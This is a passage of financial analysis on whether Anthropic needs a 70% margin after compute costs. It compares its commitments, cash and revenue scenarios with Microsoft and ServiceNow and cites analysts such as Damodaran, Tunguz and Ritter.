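If a company's compute bill is fixed, its margin after all compute costs is the share of revenue it can lose and still cover that bill. This is the best argument for a 70% margin, because with one Anthropic could lose more than half its sales and still pay for its compute.

Cash can provide some of the same protection. If Anthropic's other costs were $41 billion (33 cents per dollar of the original $125 billion) and it cut none of them, it would lose about $24 billion a year after the 30% fall. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments after the share sale at roughly $200 billion. That would cover such losses for about eight years if the bill did not grow.

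However, Anthropic's commitments will rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $87 billion, Anthropic would be $29 billion a year short on compute alone and $70 billion a year short after its other costs. The $200 billion would then last less than three years. Ending the SpaceX contracts would help, but Anthropic cannot easily leave its largest cloud contracts.

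A company that started with a 70% margin would be in much less trouble. After the same 30% fall, its $163 billion of revenue would pay for $116 billion of compute and more than half of its other costs. But Anthropic could also avoid most of this danger at a 44% margin by keeping its commitments from growing faster than its sales. To maintain that margin when its compute bill reaches $116 billion, it needs about $208 billion of revenue.

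### Microsoft and ServiceNow

Lauricella was about right on Microsoft's gross margin. In the fiscal year to 30 June 2026, Microsoft made a gross profit of $225.5 billion on revenue of $331.8 billion, a margin of 68%, down from 69% the year before. The margin on its cloud business was 66%, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, and 65% in the last quarter.

Microsoft's cost of revenue includes the computers that serve its customers. In one quarter, this cost rose by 47% at the division that runs Azure, its cloud-computing service. Microsoft explained the rise by pointing to AI infrastructure for growing customer demand and to heavier use of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant.

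Microsoft treats research compute differently. In the division that sells Microsoft 365, it listed "research and development compute capacity" among the reasons for higher operating expenses, alongside AI staff and data. The cost of training a model with that compute therefore does not reduce Microsoft's 68% gross margin.

The comparable figure for Anthropic is its serving margin, which was 85% in the first half of 2026, or roughly 72% after allowing for resellers and free users. By Microsoft's method, Anthropic's margin had probably already passed 70% when Rolfes said it needed to reach that level.

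Rolfes's method can also put rough limits on Microsoft's margin. Microsoft doesn't say how much it spends on research compute, but its operating expenses totaled $70.3 billion, or 21% of revenue. Its margin after all compute is therefore between 47%, if all of those expenses were for compute, and 68%, if none were. Anthropic's margin was within that range in the second quarter, at 52%, and below it in the third, at 42%.

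Microsoft's Azure division, the part of the company most like Anthropic's suppliers, has a lower gross margin than Microsoft as a whole. The growth rates Microsoft gives for the division imply a margin of about 56% in that quarter. The same method, applied to the previous year's annual report, gives about 62% for fiscal 2025. (Both percentages are calculated from rounded figures.) Microsoft attributes the decline to its spending on AI infrastructure, so AI is pushing the division's margin further below 70%.

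Microsoft also owns data centres, so most of the $115.9 billion it spent on AI infrastructure in the year will count as an expense only in later years, while Anthropic mainly pays rent.

ServiceNow is a weaker comparison. It sells subscriptions to business software and has no training bill on Anthropic's scale. Its customers also commit to paying for a fixed period, while many of Anthropic's can cut their spending at any time. A company with less predictable sales might reasonably want a higher margin than ServiceNow's as a cushion, but we can't use either company's margin to work out what margin Anthropic needs in order to pay its suppliers.

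In *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, Tunguz found that Anthropic was valued at 17 times its expected revenue for the next year, compared with 49 times for the software company Palantir and 23 times for Cloudflare, although Anthropic was growing much faster than either. He thought investors could not yet tell whether Anthropic would become a high-margin software business or a utility that constantly needs new capital.

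### What other analysts expect

Several analysts are less concerned about the margin than Rolfes. Tunguz told Shao that higher compute costs would put more pressure on it, but he described an implied gross margin of 85%, excluding training, as healthy. Campbell Hutcheson, a senior researcher at the research organisation Epoch AI, called Anthropic's gross margins high. He argued that paying extra for compute can be rational if it lets a company reach an important level of capability before its rivals, because the resulting product can bring in much more revenue.

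If 22V Research is right that newer chips can more than make up for falling token prices, Anthropic could reach a 70% margin by expanding, rather than having to reach it before it expands.

Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told Shao that the key question is whether revenue can grow fast enough to absorb the commitments and outpace compute costs. His concern is similar to Rolfes's, but he doesn't specify a margin that Anthropic needs. Trzcinka also expects Anthropic's existing obligations to limit its access to cheap loans, so it might have to borrow at high interest rates if it ran short of cash. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) gives Anthropic a credit rating of BB+, just below investment grade, because of the commitments. But he notes that its cash and its access to new capital as a public company count in its favor.

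Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, values Anthropic at $1.48 trillion. 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收* (2026), a Chinese news report on his valuation, says he assumes revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5%. If other costs stayed at their third-quarter level of 33 to 45 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need a margin after all compute of 61% to 73% to reach that operating margin. If they fell to Microsoft's 21 cents, about 49% would be enough. Whether Anthropic needs a 70% margin therefore depends as much on its other spending as on the cost of compute.

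The margin matters a great deal to shareholders who paid a high price. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told Shao that a valuation above $1.4 trillion requires a path to at least $100 billion of annual profit after tax, or about $127 billion before tax at an assumed 21% tax rate. If other costs take 33% of revenue, Anthropic would need $342 billion of revenue to earn this at a 70% margin and about $1.15 trillion at 44%.

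The timing of revenue matters more to suppliers waiting to be paid. 金融界 reports that Damodaran's worst case puts Anthropic's 2036 revenue at $200 billion. That is slightly more than the $188 billion a year Anthropic would need, at a 44% margin, to meet its commitments through the end of 2030, but it would come at least six years too late.
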